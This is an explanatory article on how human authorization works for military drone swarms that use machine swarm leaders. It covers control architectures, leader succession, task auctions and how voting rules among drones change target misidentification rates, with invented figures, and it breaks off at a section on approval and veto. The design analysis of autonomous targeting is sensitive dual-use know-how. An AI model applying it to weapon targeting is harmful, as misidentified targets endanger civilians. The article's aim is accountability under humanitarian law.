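# Human authority over military drone swarms led by machine leaders

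## What a military drone swarm is and how people authorize an attack

A military drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another to carry out a common task. Armed forces want swarms mostly because many cheap aircraft can search a wide area quickly, or attack from several sides until a defender runs out of missiles. One person cannot steer dozens of aircraft by hand, so the operator directs the group and software on the drones assigns each drone its part. In some designs, one drone, called the swarm leader, receives the orders and passes tasks or targets to the others, called followers.

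Authority over a swarm is split between a commander, who has the military authority to order an attack, and an operator, who instructs the swarm and monitors it. Approval is a person's decision that force may be used, with any limits on target, place and time. A rifle shot usually hits soon after the approval and close to where it was given, but a swarm can strike many minutes later and several kilometers away, and software may make the choices in between.

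### What makes a group of drones a swarm

There is no generally accepted definition of a drone swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, defines a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively toward a goal. It lists five features: mass, diversity (the drones may carry different sensors or weapons), collaborative behavior, communication inside the group, and autonomy with decentralized control. Mass is a poor guide, since experts put the minimum anywhere from two drones to 40. Communication is a better guide, and it doesn't have to be by radio. A drone can watch its neighbors or use a model to predict what the others will do next. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) treats internal communication and coordination as the defining feature, and calls a mass attack without it a "proto-swarm".

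One rough test of a swarm is whether the other drones can take over a task when the drone doing it fails. They cannot in a salvo, which is a batch of weapons that leave at about the same time and fly separate routes to separate targets, so the failed weapon's target survives. A light show also fails the test. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an outside computer commanded every one of them. Sending one command to many drones from a single application does not make them a swarm either if, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, the drones do not communicate and coordinate with each other.

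These can all look alike from the ground. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that an outsider who does not know the algorithms will struggle to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that do not coordinate with each other. Video of forty drones arriving together is therefore weak evidence of who or what chose their targets.

Definitions of a drone swarm differ. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sets the minimum at three drones and includes preprogrammed flight paths among the ways to control a swarm. Under that definition, the light show would count. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, Bates and Quick (2025) reserve the word for a group that keeps a shared picture of the situation and decides jointly, with no central controller or designated leader. They had seen no swarm that met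 this standard by August 2025. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software the article recommends, and so has a commercial interest in the strict definition. The article's technical objection is still fair, because a group that depends on one leader may fall apart if that leader is lost.

Their definition would be a bad choice for thinking about authority because it excludes groups with a swarm leader, in which a single machine may pass target choices to many others. Verbruggen reports that many roboticists also exclude centrally led groups, but includes them because policy debates do. Including them seems right, though it means that much of what companies and armies now call swarming is a borderline case. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, prefers a plainer label for current technology, "Single Operator, Multi-Platform",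 meaning one person with many drones.

### Operation Spider's Web

The best-known mass drone attack of recent years does not fit the definition. On June 1, 2025, small attack drones flew out of wooden cabins on trucks near several Russian air bases and dived at the bombers parked there. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had spent about 18 months preparing the operation, which it named Spider's Web. The SBU claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, based on video and satellite images.

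Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, Volodymyr Zelensky said in the President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025). The pilots gathered at a control point, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*. They controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, while autopilot software held each aircraft steady through the signal delay, as Kateryna Bondar explains in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The coordination took place among people, and the operation is an example of unit-level control, in which a person decides for each drone or each strike. Under swarm-level control, a person decides for the group and the drones divide the work.

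The SBU also stated that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a preplanned route, and that the warhead detonated automatically on reaching a designated target. Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an autonomous strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis on the US law and policy site Just Security, describes the drones as having onboard vision that could identify and prioritize targets, but the operators as selecting the final target groups on their screens. These accounts differ somewhat, but none describes the drones dividing the bombers among themselves. On the most autonomous reading, a drone that had lost contact with its pilot completed an attack that people had already aimed.

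Other Ukrainian drones come closer to a swarm. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes drones running software from the company Swarmer, in which a reconnaissance drone maps the route and the bomber drones set their order of attack among themselves. Swarmer says people approve the strikes. If so, a person decides whether to attack, and the drones set the sequence.

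### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The table follows the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, but regroups the steps slightly because the "target" step contains two separate human acts, choosing and approving.

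| Step | What happens | Who traditionally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding (find) | Sensors detect something that may be a target | Intelligence staff and sensor crews, working to the commander's priorities |
| Identifying (fix, track) | People confirm what it is and where it is, then keep it in view; if they lose it, they may have to identify it again | Sensor crews, analysts and operations staff |
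| Selecting (target) | Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, and match a weapon to it | Operations staff, with legal advice |
| Approving (target) | Someone with the authority to do so permits the attack | A commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority |
| Striking (engage) | The order reaches the weapon's operator, who carries it out | A pilot or weapon operator |
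| Assessing (assess) | Staff compare the result with the intended effect and may recommend a second strike | Intelligence staff |

The authority to approve an attack is delegated more than the table shows. For the most important targets, the commander of the whole joint force may keep it or pass it to the officer in charge of air operations, who may pass it down again, for example to the director of the air operations center or the chief of its combat operations division. Under the doctrine, it should go to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the people operating the weapons. Aircrews can also receive it, along with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. When a mission is planned in advance, usually over 72 to 96 hours, the pilot normally holds it from the start.

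Armed forces have long delegated the decision to attack to lower ranks, with conditions, so it would be wrong to compare a swarm with a general who personally approves every bomb. But in all these arrangements, the last person in the chain of command could look at the target, or at least at a sensor's picture of it, and hold fire if something seemed wrong.

The steps also overlap when one machine can do several of them. If an armed aircraft detects the target itself, finding and identifying happen almost at the same time, and approval may come without lengthy coordination. A swarm takes this further, since the same drones can search, identify, track and strike within a minute or two. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that once a person has launched it, a swarm exercises a kind of tactical control over its own parts, directing locally which drone moves where. In their example, a human operator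 decides which target to attack and authorizes the swarm as a whole, and the drones then work out which of them should strike, based on distance and payload. The operator still selects the target and approves the attack but no longer chooses which drone strikes, which may not matter much if the drones are identical.

The same paper warns against looking only at the last step. People make decisions at several levels of command, and each decision narrows the next. An analyst who nominates one target and leaves out another shapes the commander's choices. Before any swarm takes off, people have set the objective, gathered the intelligence and picked the weapon. A decision made well before the strike can be a serious one, but it can also be out of date by the time the drones arrive.

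### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate reduces human authority over an attack to whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop." A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if no person approves or supervises after activation.

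The Pentagon uses different terms, defined in its Directive 3000.09 as it stood in July 2026. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one can engage only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon falls between the two because it acts alone but a person can step in. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

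The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is hard to apply to swarms. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if no person ever looked at the particular tank it hit, because the operator may select a group of targets. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether a lone tank behind a barn still belongs to the group the operator selected, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one.

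The labels also describe how people use a weapon at least as much as what it can do. The US company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with the operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each engagement, which puts the operator "in the loop". The same aircraft can change category when someone changes a setting or a standing order, so an investigator cannot determine who decided on an attack from the drone's model alone.

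A single label may not describe a person's role throughout a swarm attack. A person can be in the loop for the decision to hit a radar, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop when the drones decide which of them dives first.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, determines whether an attack is lawful, whichever of these terms applies. Burak Oktenli points out in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that IHL binds a commander who uses a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require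 them to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

### Twenty-four drones and a box on the map

Suppose a commander sends 24 drones to destroy air-defense vehicles. The drones fly in four squads of six. In each squad, one drone is the swarm leader and the other five are followers. The commander has drawn a 4 km by 3 km box on the map and set a 30-minute limit. An operator watches from a ground station.

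Intelligence staff have judged that the enemy keeps such vehicles in the area, and the commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time. But nobody has yet chosen a specific vehicle to attack. Twelve square kilometers can hold missile launchers, wrecks, decoys and a farmer's truck, and within half an hour a working vehicle can move or a family can walk past.

In minute 22, a follower drone in the third squad destroys a vehicle. The operator may have looked at a picture of the vehicle a few seconds earlier and approved the strike. Or the squad's machine leader may have put the vehicle on a list that appeared on the operator's screen, and the operator let it stand. Or perhaps no person ever saw the vehicle, and the last relevant human decision was the commander's order before takeoff, which specified a type of vehicle and a geographic box. In all three cases, an official account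 could truthfully say that a human authorized the attack.

Oktenli expects a court or an investigator to ask who decided, and based on what. For a swarm, they would also need to ask what each person decided, about which target, and when. One person may have chosen the type of target and another the particular vehicle, half an hour apart, or nobody may have chosen the vehicle at all.

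## What a swarm leader does and how its decisions reach the other drones

In the example of the 24 drones, one explanation for the destroyed vehicle was that the third squad's swarm leader had put it on a list of targets. Many swarm leaders can't do that. Engineers call a drone a leader if it guides the other drones' movement, relays messages to them, assigns them tasks or selects their targets, and some leaders do only one of these jobs. A leader that selects targets takes a decision about force away from people. One that assigns tasks can take away part of that decision, while one that only guides movement or relays messages mostly leaves it with people.

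### Four jobs called leading

A leader's simplest job is to guide movement. The followers hold a set position relative to the leader or fly along its path, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that engineers often use a leader for this kind of formation flying. If a person has already picked the target, it hardly matters which aircraft flies in front. The choice matters a little more during a search, because the leader's route determines which roads the cameras pass over.

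A relay carries messages between the operator and drones that are too far away to communicate with the operator directly. *Intelligent Swarm* (Adoni, Fareedh and colleagues, 2024) describes a "gateway" drone that communicates with the ground station and passes the messages on to the other drones. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, lists Russian repeater drones that reportedly extend the range of other drones to as much as 60 km. A relay that passes messages on unchanged makes no decisions, but the operator still depends on it, because an order to stop may have to go through the same aircraft as the order to attack.

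Assigning tasks means deciding which drone does what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which the human sets the goals and chooses the locations and targets of interest, and the leader gives each drone a task and a flight path. Adoni and colleagues flew a civilian version, in which two leaders supervised four followers during an outdoor survey. In an attack, if the drones carry different warheads or come from different directions, the choice of drone can affect what happens to a house next to the target.

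A leader that selects targets compares sensor data with a description of a target type and sends the matches to the followers as targets. Each follower receives a position and an instruction to strike. The message may look identical whether a person or the leader chose the position, so the follower's own record may not be enough to establish who selected the target.

### Where the operator's command goes

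Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish four control architectures, which determine where a command enters the swarm and how it becomes tasks for individual drones.

Under centralized control, one drone receives the command and assigns tasks to each of the others. This is comparable to air traffic control, where a tower coordinates aircraft flown by pilots. If people do the controller's work, the group is arguably no longer a swarm. Under hierarchical control, the operator's command goes to several squad leaders, which each instruct their own squad. The 24 drones with four leaders are organized this way.

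The other two architectures need no leader. Under ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts one command to the whole swarm and each drone decides how to carry it out. Under behavioral control, every drone carries a library of programmed behaviors and the operator picks one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a search that changes into tracking, or even targeting, once a drone finds the object it is looking for, so an operator who selects that search may be starting an attack.

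| Architecture | Who receives the command | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One leader | Behavior is easier to predict, because detailed commands pass through a single step | Losing the leader can cripple the swarm |
| Hierarchical | Several squad leaders | Copes better with disrupted communications and can react quickly at squad level | Instructions take longer to spread as the group grows |
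| Ensemble-level | Every drone | No single point of failure, and it can work with little communication | Specific actions are hard to predict |
| Behavioral | Every drone, as a choice of program | No single point of failure, and more predictable than ensemble-level control | Copes badly with situations that nobody programmed |

The same study ranks the architectures by resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence during the mission, and none comes first on all five. The rankings are relative judgments based largely on interviews and literature, so they are closer to informed opinion than to test results. Still, the general pattern is plausible. The designs that best survive losses and jamming tend to be the ones an operator can influence least once they are flying, which is unwelcome for anyone who wants people to keep close control.

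How much this matters depends on the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a commander may care most about resilience and speed in an attack meant to overwhelm air defenses. Predictability may matter more against soft targets.

Claims about speed are hard to compare because writers measure different things. Verbruggen writes that centralized swarms find good-enough solutions quickly but distribute commands slowly, so a leader can produce a plan quickly and still take a long time to get it to a hundred drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli measure the time from the human's command to the swarm's action, which favors broadcasting the command.

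### How the drones settle the rest

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Paul Scharre (2015), a former US Army Ranger who writes on military robotics, sets out an older and widely cited scheme. Its four models run from centralized control through hierarchical control and coordination by consensus to emergent coordination. They come from a report that CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, released the previous October.

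The centralized and hierarchical models are the same in both schemes. Consensus and emergence describe how drones coordinate with each other, whereas ensemble-level and behavioral control describe how a person's command reaches them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli therefore treat consensus and emergence as coordination methods, which a designer can combine with any of the architectures. Their scheme is more useful for thinking about authority. An operator may broadcast a command to all the drones, which then vote, or send it to a leader that tells the others what to do.

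In the leader-follower method, the other drones take one drone's output as their instruction. Decisions are quick and easy to trace to one machine, but the followers depend on that machine being right. In the consensus method, the drones exchange messages until they agree, for instance by voting or holding an auction. Scharre expects this to work even when the drones can send each other only small amounts of data, though they may need several rounds to reach a good solution.

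Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add a method based on utility functions, which are formulas that score possible actions by their costs and benefits. A swarm guarding a ship might score each move by how much it reduces the expected damage from fast attack boats. People still make an important decision beforehand, when they write the formula.

With emergent coordination, each drone reacts to what its neighbors do, as fish do in a school. The drones send each other no direct messages, so there is no link between them to jam. This method is also the hardest to predict, even for engineers who know what each drone can do. Russia's V2U attack drone may be an example. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists found no parts for operator control in intercepted V2Us, and that the drones appeared to coordinate by visual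 markings. If so, investigators might find no message ordering a strike because none was sent.

Real swarms will probably mix these methods. A swarm could pool its sensor data by consensus and still follow one leader's route. Scharre imagines using emergent coordination for small movements, machine controllers to maneuver whole squads, and people to make the larger decisions. In a mixed swarm, you can learn little about who or what chose a target from the label given to the whole system.

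### When a swarm loses its leader

A swarm with one leader can keep operating after losing that drone, because designers can set an order of succession. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give two simple rules, under which the lead passes either to the drone with the lowest tail number or to the one flying highest. The successor needs the equipment and software to lead, so in a swarm with one sophisticated leader and 23 simple followers, no other drone can take over.

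If the drone with the lowest tail number takes over, the operator can know the order of succession before takeoff. Under the altitude rule, the successor depends on where the drones are at that moment, and the operator has to find out which one took over. But the highest drone may well have a clearer view of the others, while the drone with the lowest tail number could be at the far edge of the group.

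When a leader fails, choosing its replacement is the easy part of the recovery. Adoni and colleagues divide recovery from a failure into three steps: identify the problem, select a drone to continue the task, and establish how far the mission had got, so that the swarm can resume it or end it safely. In an attack, the mission's status includes what people have permitted and forbidden. Suppose the operator tells the third squad's leader in minute 18 not to attack a truck because a family is sheltering behind it, and the leader crashes a second later, before passing this on. If its successor has only the target list from minute 17, it will still treat the truck as a target.

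A succession rule has to cover the transfer of approvals as well as control. The new leader needs the current boundaries, the time limit, the targets the squad has already struck and any cancellations. If it can't confirm these, the cautious design is to stop attacking until a person confirms them, but a person may be unable to do so while the link is lost.

### An auction among three drones

An auction needn't transfer much authority to machines. Suppose a person has chosen three targets: a missile launcher, a radar and a command truck. Three armed drones are available. Each drone's bid for a target is the number of minutes it needs to get there.

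| | Launcher | Radar | Command truck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Drone B | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Drone C | 4 | 7 | 12 |

The software offers one target at a time. Each unassigned drone sends its flying time to that target as a bid, and the lowest bid wins. If the launcher is offered first, drone A wins it with a bid of 2 minutes. Drone B then wins the radar with 6 minutes, while drone C bids 7. C is left with the truck, which takes it 12 minutes to reach, so the total flying time is 20 minutes.

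A leader that had all nine numbers could find a better plan. It would send A to the radar, B to the truck and C to the launcher, for a total of 3 + 8 + 4 = 15 minutes. The auction would reach the same plan if the software offered the radar first, then the truck, then the launcher. A leader usually has to collect all the data to find the best plan, whereas an auction needs only short messages but may produce a worse one.

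Under both plans, the drones hit the same three targets, all chosen by a person, but the timing differs. They strike the truck after 12 minutes in the first plan and after 8 in the second, and a bus can pull up next to it in those four minutes. The way the leader assigns tasks can therefore lengthen the time between approval and strike, even though the approval stays the same.

The bids also leave out any factor that nobody included in the formula for calculating them. Suppose drone B carries the largest warhead and the truck is parked beside a clinic. A person who knows this can forbid B from taking the truck. The best remaining plans send A there instead, and the total rises from 15 minutes to 17. The increase is small, but someone has to know about the clinic and set the restriction before the bidding starts, and the bidding may take a fraction of a second.

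If the leader can add a fourth column for a vehicle that its own camera has just found, it selects a target by adding that column. The drones bid as before, and the auction still only assigns tasks.

### A person's target list and a leader's target list

In the 4 km by 3 km box, a person's list might be three air-defense vehicles that analysts found in reconnaissance pictures and staff have already checked. A machine leader would start from the commander's description of the target type, search the box, and list every object that resembles the description closely enough.

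The person's list may be out of date by the time the swarm arrives. The leader's list may be only seconds old, but perhaps nobody has checked that the software identified the objects on it correctly.

People also leave things off a target list for reasons that a camera can't detect. A commander may spare a launcher because troops hope to capture it, or because it stands near a closed school that is housing refugees. A machine leader can account for such a reason only if someone has turned it into a rule or drawn a zone on its map.

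A person who names three vehicles has authorized attacks on only those three. If the order instead names a type of vehicle, the swarm may attack every match in the box, up to the number of armed drones, unless the order also sets a maximum.

In an awkward intermediate case, the leader only updates the positions of targets on a person's list. This seems harmless if a launcher has moved 50 meters along an empty road, but if it has driven 800 meters and joined a line of similar trucks, finding it again requires a new identification, even if the software records it as a position update. A policy that lets leaders "track" approved targets but not "select" new ones would need to set a limit on how long a drone can lose sight of a vehicle before a person has to look again.

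### Oktenli's three patterns

Several drones may produce conflicting readings of the same object. The composition rule combines the drones' readings into one decision to act. In the Lieber Institute article on accountability, Burak Oktenli describes three patterns of group decision and connects each to the war in Ukraine.

In one pattern, a small group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. In another, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, even if many are lost. In a third, one lead element coordinates and the others follow. Oktenli thinks responsibility is easiest to trace when every drone has to confirm, and that it spreads across the whole group when success depends on the group. With a lead element, the decision is easy to locate, but misleading the leader also misleads all the drones that follow it.

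The distinctions are useful. The examples from the war are much weaker.

For the unanimous pattern, Oktenli points to early Ukrainian small-unit drone teams, as described in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's work on lessons from the war, but doesn't name a publication. The source is probably Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), in *The War in Ukraine*. They describe small drones that drop grenades, ram targets under a pilot's control, direct artillery and help infantry teams see their surroundings, but they judge that "true" swarming remained elusive. People flying drones as a team may well talk before they attack, which is different from software waiting for every drone to reach its threshold. Oktenli blurs this difference by describing the thresholds as belonging to the drones and then calling the confirmations human. Recording a machine's confirmation, however well, doesn't make it a human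 one.

Oktenli cites work by CSIS, a Washington think tank, for the pattern of collective success, but says only that Ukraine is moving in this direction. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports progress in partial autonomy, but it treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage. This supports a trend toward more software, but it does not show that a group decision rule exists.

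Another problem is that "enough drones got through" measures an attack's success and doesn't determine whether to attack. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which summarizes a RUSI study, about one attacking drone in ten reaches its target once the defenses are saturated or broken. If each drone's chance were independent, a planner who sent 30 would have about a 96% chance that at least one arrived. This helps the planner decide how many drones to send, but not whether the building they would hit is the right target.

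Oktenli says RUSI analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes as following the lead-element pattern. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a RUSI paper published a month after Oktenli's article, describes the opening phase in 2022 differently. Russian cruise missile attacks then appeared highly scripted and aimed at known targets. For strikes on air-defense systems, target data went to the strategic command in Moscow and then to the military districts, which built it into a 24-hour strike plan. People at headquarters ran this centralized process, so it isn't evidence that a lead drone chose targets for followers.

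A unit in Ukraine or Russia may have used one of these three patterns, but they are better treated as possible designs than as methods already demonstrated in the war.

Oktenli's more important claim is that designers fix the composition rule before the swarm flies, so a commander can't later find a human decision in a system that never required one. This seems right, though a swarm could have several composition rules. Scharre would like swarms to change how they coordinate as conditions change, for instance by using a central planner while communications are good and deciding locally when they are not. The designers would still write every rule in advance, but the commander may not know which one will apply when a drone reaches the target.

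### What the composition rule does to the error rate

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of any single drone. Suppose five drones look at the same vehicle. Each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless vehicle for a missile launcher and an 80% chance of recognizing a real launcher. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the drones' errors are independent, meaning that one drone's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

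If one drone's identification is enough, the swarm spares a harmless vehicle only when all five drones identify it correctly. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the swarm mistakes the vehicle for a launcher 22.6% of the time. It misses a real launcher only when all five drones miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

If all five drones must agree, a false identification requires five mistakes, with a chance of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But all five must also recognize a real launcher, and the chance of that is only 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. If only a majority must agree, you add the chances that exactly three, four or five drones identify the vehicle as a launcher.

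| Composition rule | Harmless vehicle wrongly identified | Real launcher correctly identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| At least three of five | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| All five | about 0.00003% | 32.8% |
| Leader alone | 5% | 80% |

The majority does better than the leader alone on both counts. But getting three drones to look at the same vehicle takes time, and a launcher can drive off in the meantime, so whether to use the majority depends on the mission.

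The number of false identifications also depends on how many harmless vehicles there are. Suppose the box contains 10 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles, and the swarm examines them all. Under the any-one rule, it would identify practically all 10 launchers but also mistake about 23 harmless vehicles for launchers, so roughly two-thirds of its identifications would be wrong. The leader alone would find eight launchers and misidentify five harmless vehicles. A majority would find between nine and ten launchers on average and make a false identification in about one such mission out of nine.

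Group size also affects how often a rule leads to mistakes. If all 24 drones in the example looked at a harmless vehicle and any one of them could trigger an attack, the chance of a false identification would rise to about 71%. If all 24 had to agree, they would recognize a real launcher about once in 200 tries. A commander who tested a rule with five drones can't assume it is equally safe with 24.

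The leader's 5% error rate also doesn't show how its errors spread. If five drones each independently judge one of five harmless trucks of the same model, with a 5% chance of error each, they make a quarter of a mistake on average, and the chance that they get all five wrong is about one in 3.2 million. If a leader instead judges the model once and assigns a truck to each drone, the average is the same, but the chance that all five trucks are attacked rises to one in 20.

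Requiring the follower to identify the vehicle with its own sensors before it strikes would help, because both drones would then have to be wrong for a harmless vehicle to be hit. The chance of that would fall to 0.25%, but the chance of correctly identifying a launcher would also fall, to 64%. One of the more useful questions about a swarm with a leader is therefore whether followers check the target or simply fly to the position they receive.

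### When the drones make the same mistake

This protection depends on the drones making independent errors, and in a real swarm they probably won't. Drones from the same production batch are likely to run the same recognition software, trained on the same pictures. If that software mistakes a truck with a crane for a missile launcher, checking with a second and third drone adds little. Fog, a good decoy or a similar viewing angle can also fool them all at once.

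A simple model gives a rough estimate of the damage. It assumes that in some share of cases, all five drones give the same answer for a common reason, and that this answer is as reliable as one drone's. In the remaining cases, their errors are independent. Each drone's individual figures are still 5% and 80%.

| Share of cases with a common answer | False identification by majority | Correct identification by majority |
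|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 87.1% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

If the drones share a common answer in only a fifth of cases, the majority makes about nine times as many false identifications as it would with independent errors. The rate rises far more under the all-five rule, from one in 3.2 million to about one in 100. If the drones always give the same answer, the majority is no better than a leader alone.

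Communication between the drones can make this worse. If they pool their sensor data before voting, a single bad reading can affect every vote. Oktenli warns that an enemy could distort a swarm's shared picture over weeks while its internal records stay consistent with one another. Both the operator and an investigator who read the logs afterward would then see five drones in agreement.

Giving the drones different sensors and recognition software from separate developers should help. A painted decoy that fools a camera, for example, may not fool a thermal sensor. But both measures make a swarm less appealing, since part of its appeal is that it consists of many cheap, identical aircraft. Armies would also have to put several drones in front of the same vehicle and count how often they are wrong together, because testing each drone separately gives 5% and 80% in every row of the table.

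## What a person approves when approving a swarm attack

A person who approves a swarm attack may be permitting one drone to dive at one truck, or whatever the swarm does in the next half hour. What the approval covers determines whether anyone looks at a vehicle before a drone hits it, and the drone's error rate matters most when no one does.

### Four objects of approval

In strike approval, a person permits each strike individually. The operator sees a recent picture of a vehicle, lets one drone attack it, and then decides again before the next strike. The drone can still fly itself to the target, so the operator doesn't have to steer it.

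In list approval, a person permits attacks on a set of identified targets and the swarm divides them among its drones, as in the auction for the launcher, the radar and the command truck. The person knows what each target is and where it was last observed. The swarm also determines when each drone arrives and from which direction.

In class approval, a person permits attacks on a type of target within a given area and period. The person has reason to think such targets are there, and may know roughly how many civilians live nearby, but hasn't seen the vehicle that a drone will hit. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organization PAX, explains that the weapon compares sensor data with a target profile, a set of conditions such as a heat shape or a radar signal. Other objects can meet the same conditions, so a commander who approves attacks on "air-defense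 vehicles" is in effect approving attacks on anything that fits the profile.

In result approval, a person permits whatever attacks will achieve an outcome, such as "clear the air defenses." The person knows the purpose, and the machines choose both the kinds of objects to attack and the individual targets. A drone can disable a radar by destroying either the radar itself or the generator that powers it, and that generator may also run a village's water pump.

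The table applies the four levels to the 24 drones, on the assumption that each of the 20 followers carries one warhead and the four swarm leaders carry none.

| Object of approval | Order in the example | What the person knows at the time | What the machines still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | "Drone 14 may hit this vehicle" | What the vehicle and its surroundings looked like seconds ago, and which drone will strike | The flight path |
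| A list | "Destroy these three vehicles" | What each vehicle is, and where it was at the last check | Which drones strike which vehicle, when, and from which direction |
| A class | "Destroy air-defense vehicles in this box for the next 30 minutes" | The type of target, the area, the time limit, and general intelligence about the box | Which objects count as air-defense vehicles, and everything in the row above |
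| A result | "Clear the air defenses before our aircraft arrive" | The purpose, and what success would look like | What kinds of object to attack, when the job is done, and everything in the two rows above |

One operation often contains several of these approvals. For example, a commander tells the staff to clear the air defenses, the staff draw up a list of targets, and an operator approves each strike. People normally give each other orders to achieve a result, so finding such an order in the records doesn't show that machines chose the targets. To find out whether they did, an investigator should look for the narrowest approval that any person gave before the strike.

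The line between a list of targets and a class of targets isn't sharp, which is also why the phrase "specific target groups" in the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is hard to interpret. Six vehicles in a convoy that the operator is watching are a list, while any launcher in a given area is a class. A rough test is whether the operator could count the targets beforehand and would therefore notice if the swarm hit an extra one.

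"Swarm-level control" can mean that a person approved a list of targets, a class of targets or a result, so the term doesn't show whether a person chose the targets.

### The forms an order can take

An approval has to reach the drones as some kind of instruction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe five ways of instructing a swarm.

A low-level command specifies a simple task. In one example, the operator sends the swarm to an area to look for red things and form a protective boundary around any it finds. Someone must first program what counts as a "red thing" and a "boundary".

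An order can instead express higher-level intent and leave the steps to the robots. At a fire, the operator might tell them to secure a perimeter, and they would work out together what that involves. Armies already command people this way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, in which the commander's intent is a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Getting such intent across to a swarm is much harder. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "establish air supremacy."

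The operator can also choose a stored behavior, or playbook, as under behavioral control. Verbruggen expects this to be the most common method on the battlefield, but objects that playbooks express the designers' intentions, not the operator's. Operators of the Patriot missile system, for example, pick from ready-made modes, whereas commanders using the Aegis naval air-defense system write a set of rules before each mission. Weapons using a playbook can also hit the wrong target, as two did in a December 2020 test of the US Golden Horde program, according to *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021).

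In another arrangement, the machines propose a plan and a person approves it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its CODE program this way. The aircraft recommended actions, and a supervisor could accept or reject them or send the group to collect more data. How much the supervisor contributes can vary a lot. Kayser and Pletsch describe a demonstration video by the US software company Palantir in which a chatbot suggests courses of action to a military user. They quote a journalist's remark that the human does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and then approve.

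Finally, a person can limit where and when the swarm operates. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their routes in the air, so the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead. Kayser and Pletsch also want users to be able to limit the number and types of targets, the number of drones, and what the drones carry. Under class approval, a swarm with a cap of three targets would have to stop and get approval before attacking a fourth.

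The level of an order does not reliably show who chooses the targets. "Fly to the box, look for launchers, strike them" is a low-level command, but it lets the machines choose the targets. "Put these three vehicles out of action before noon" is a higher-level command, but a person has already chosen the targets. A proposed plan may show three photographed vehicles or only a shaded area on a map, and the operator presses the same button to approve either.

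### Approval and veto

An operator in the loop must approve a strike before the swarm carries it out. An operator on the loop can only veto a strike, so the swarm strikes if the operator does nothing.

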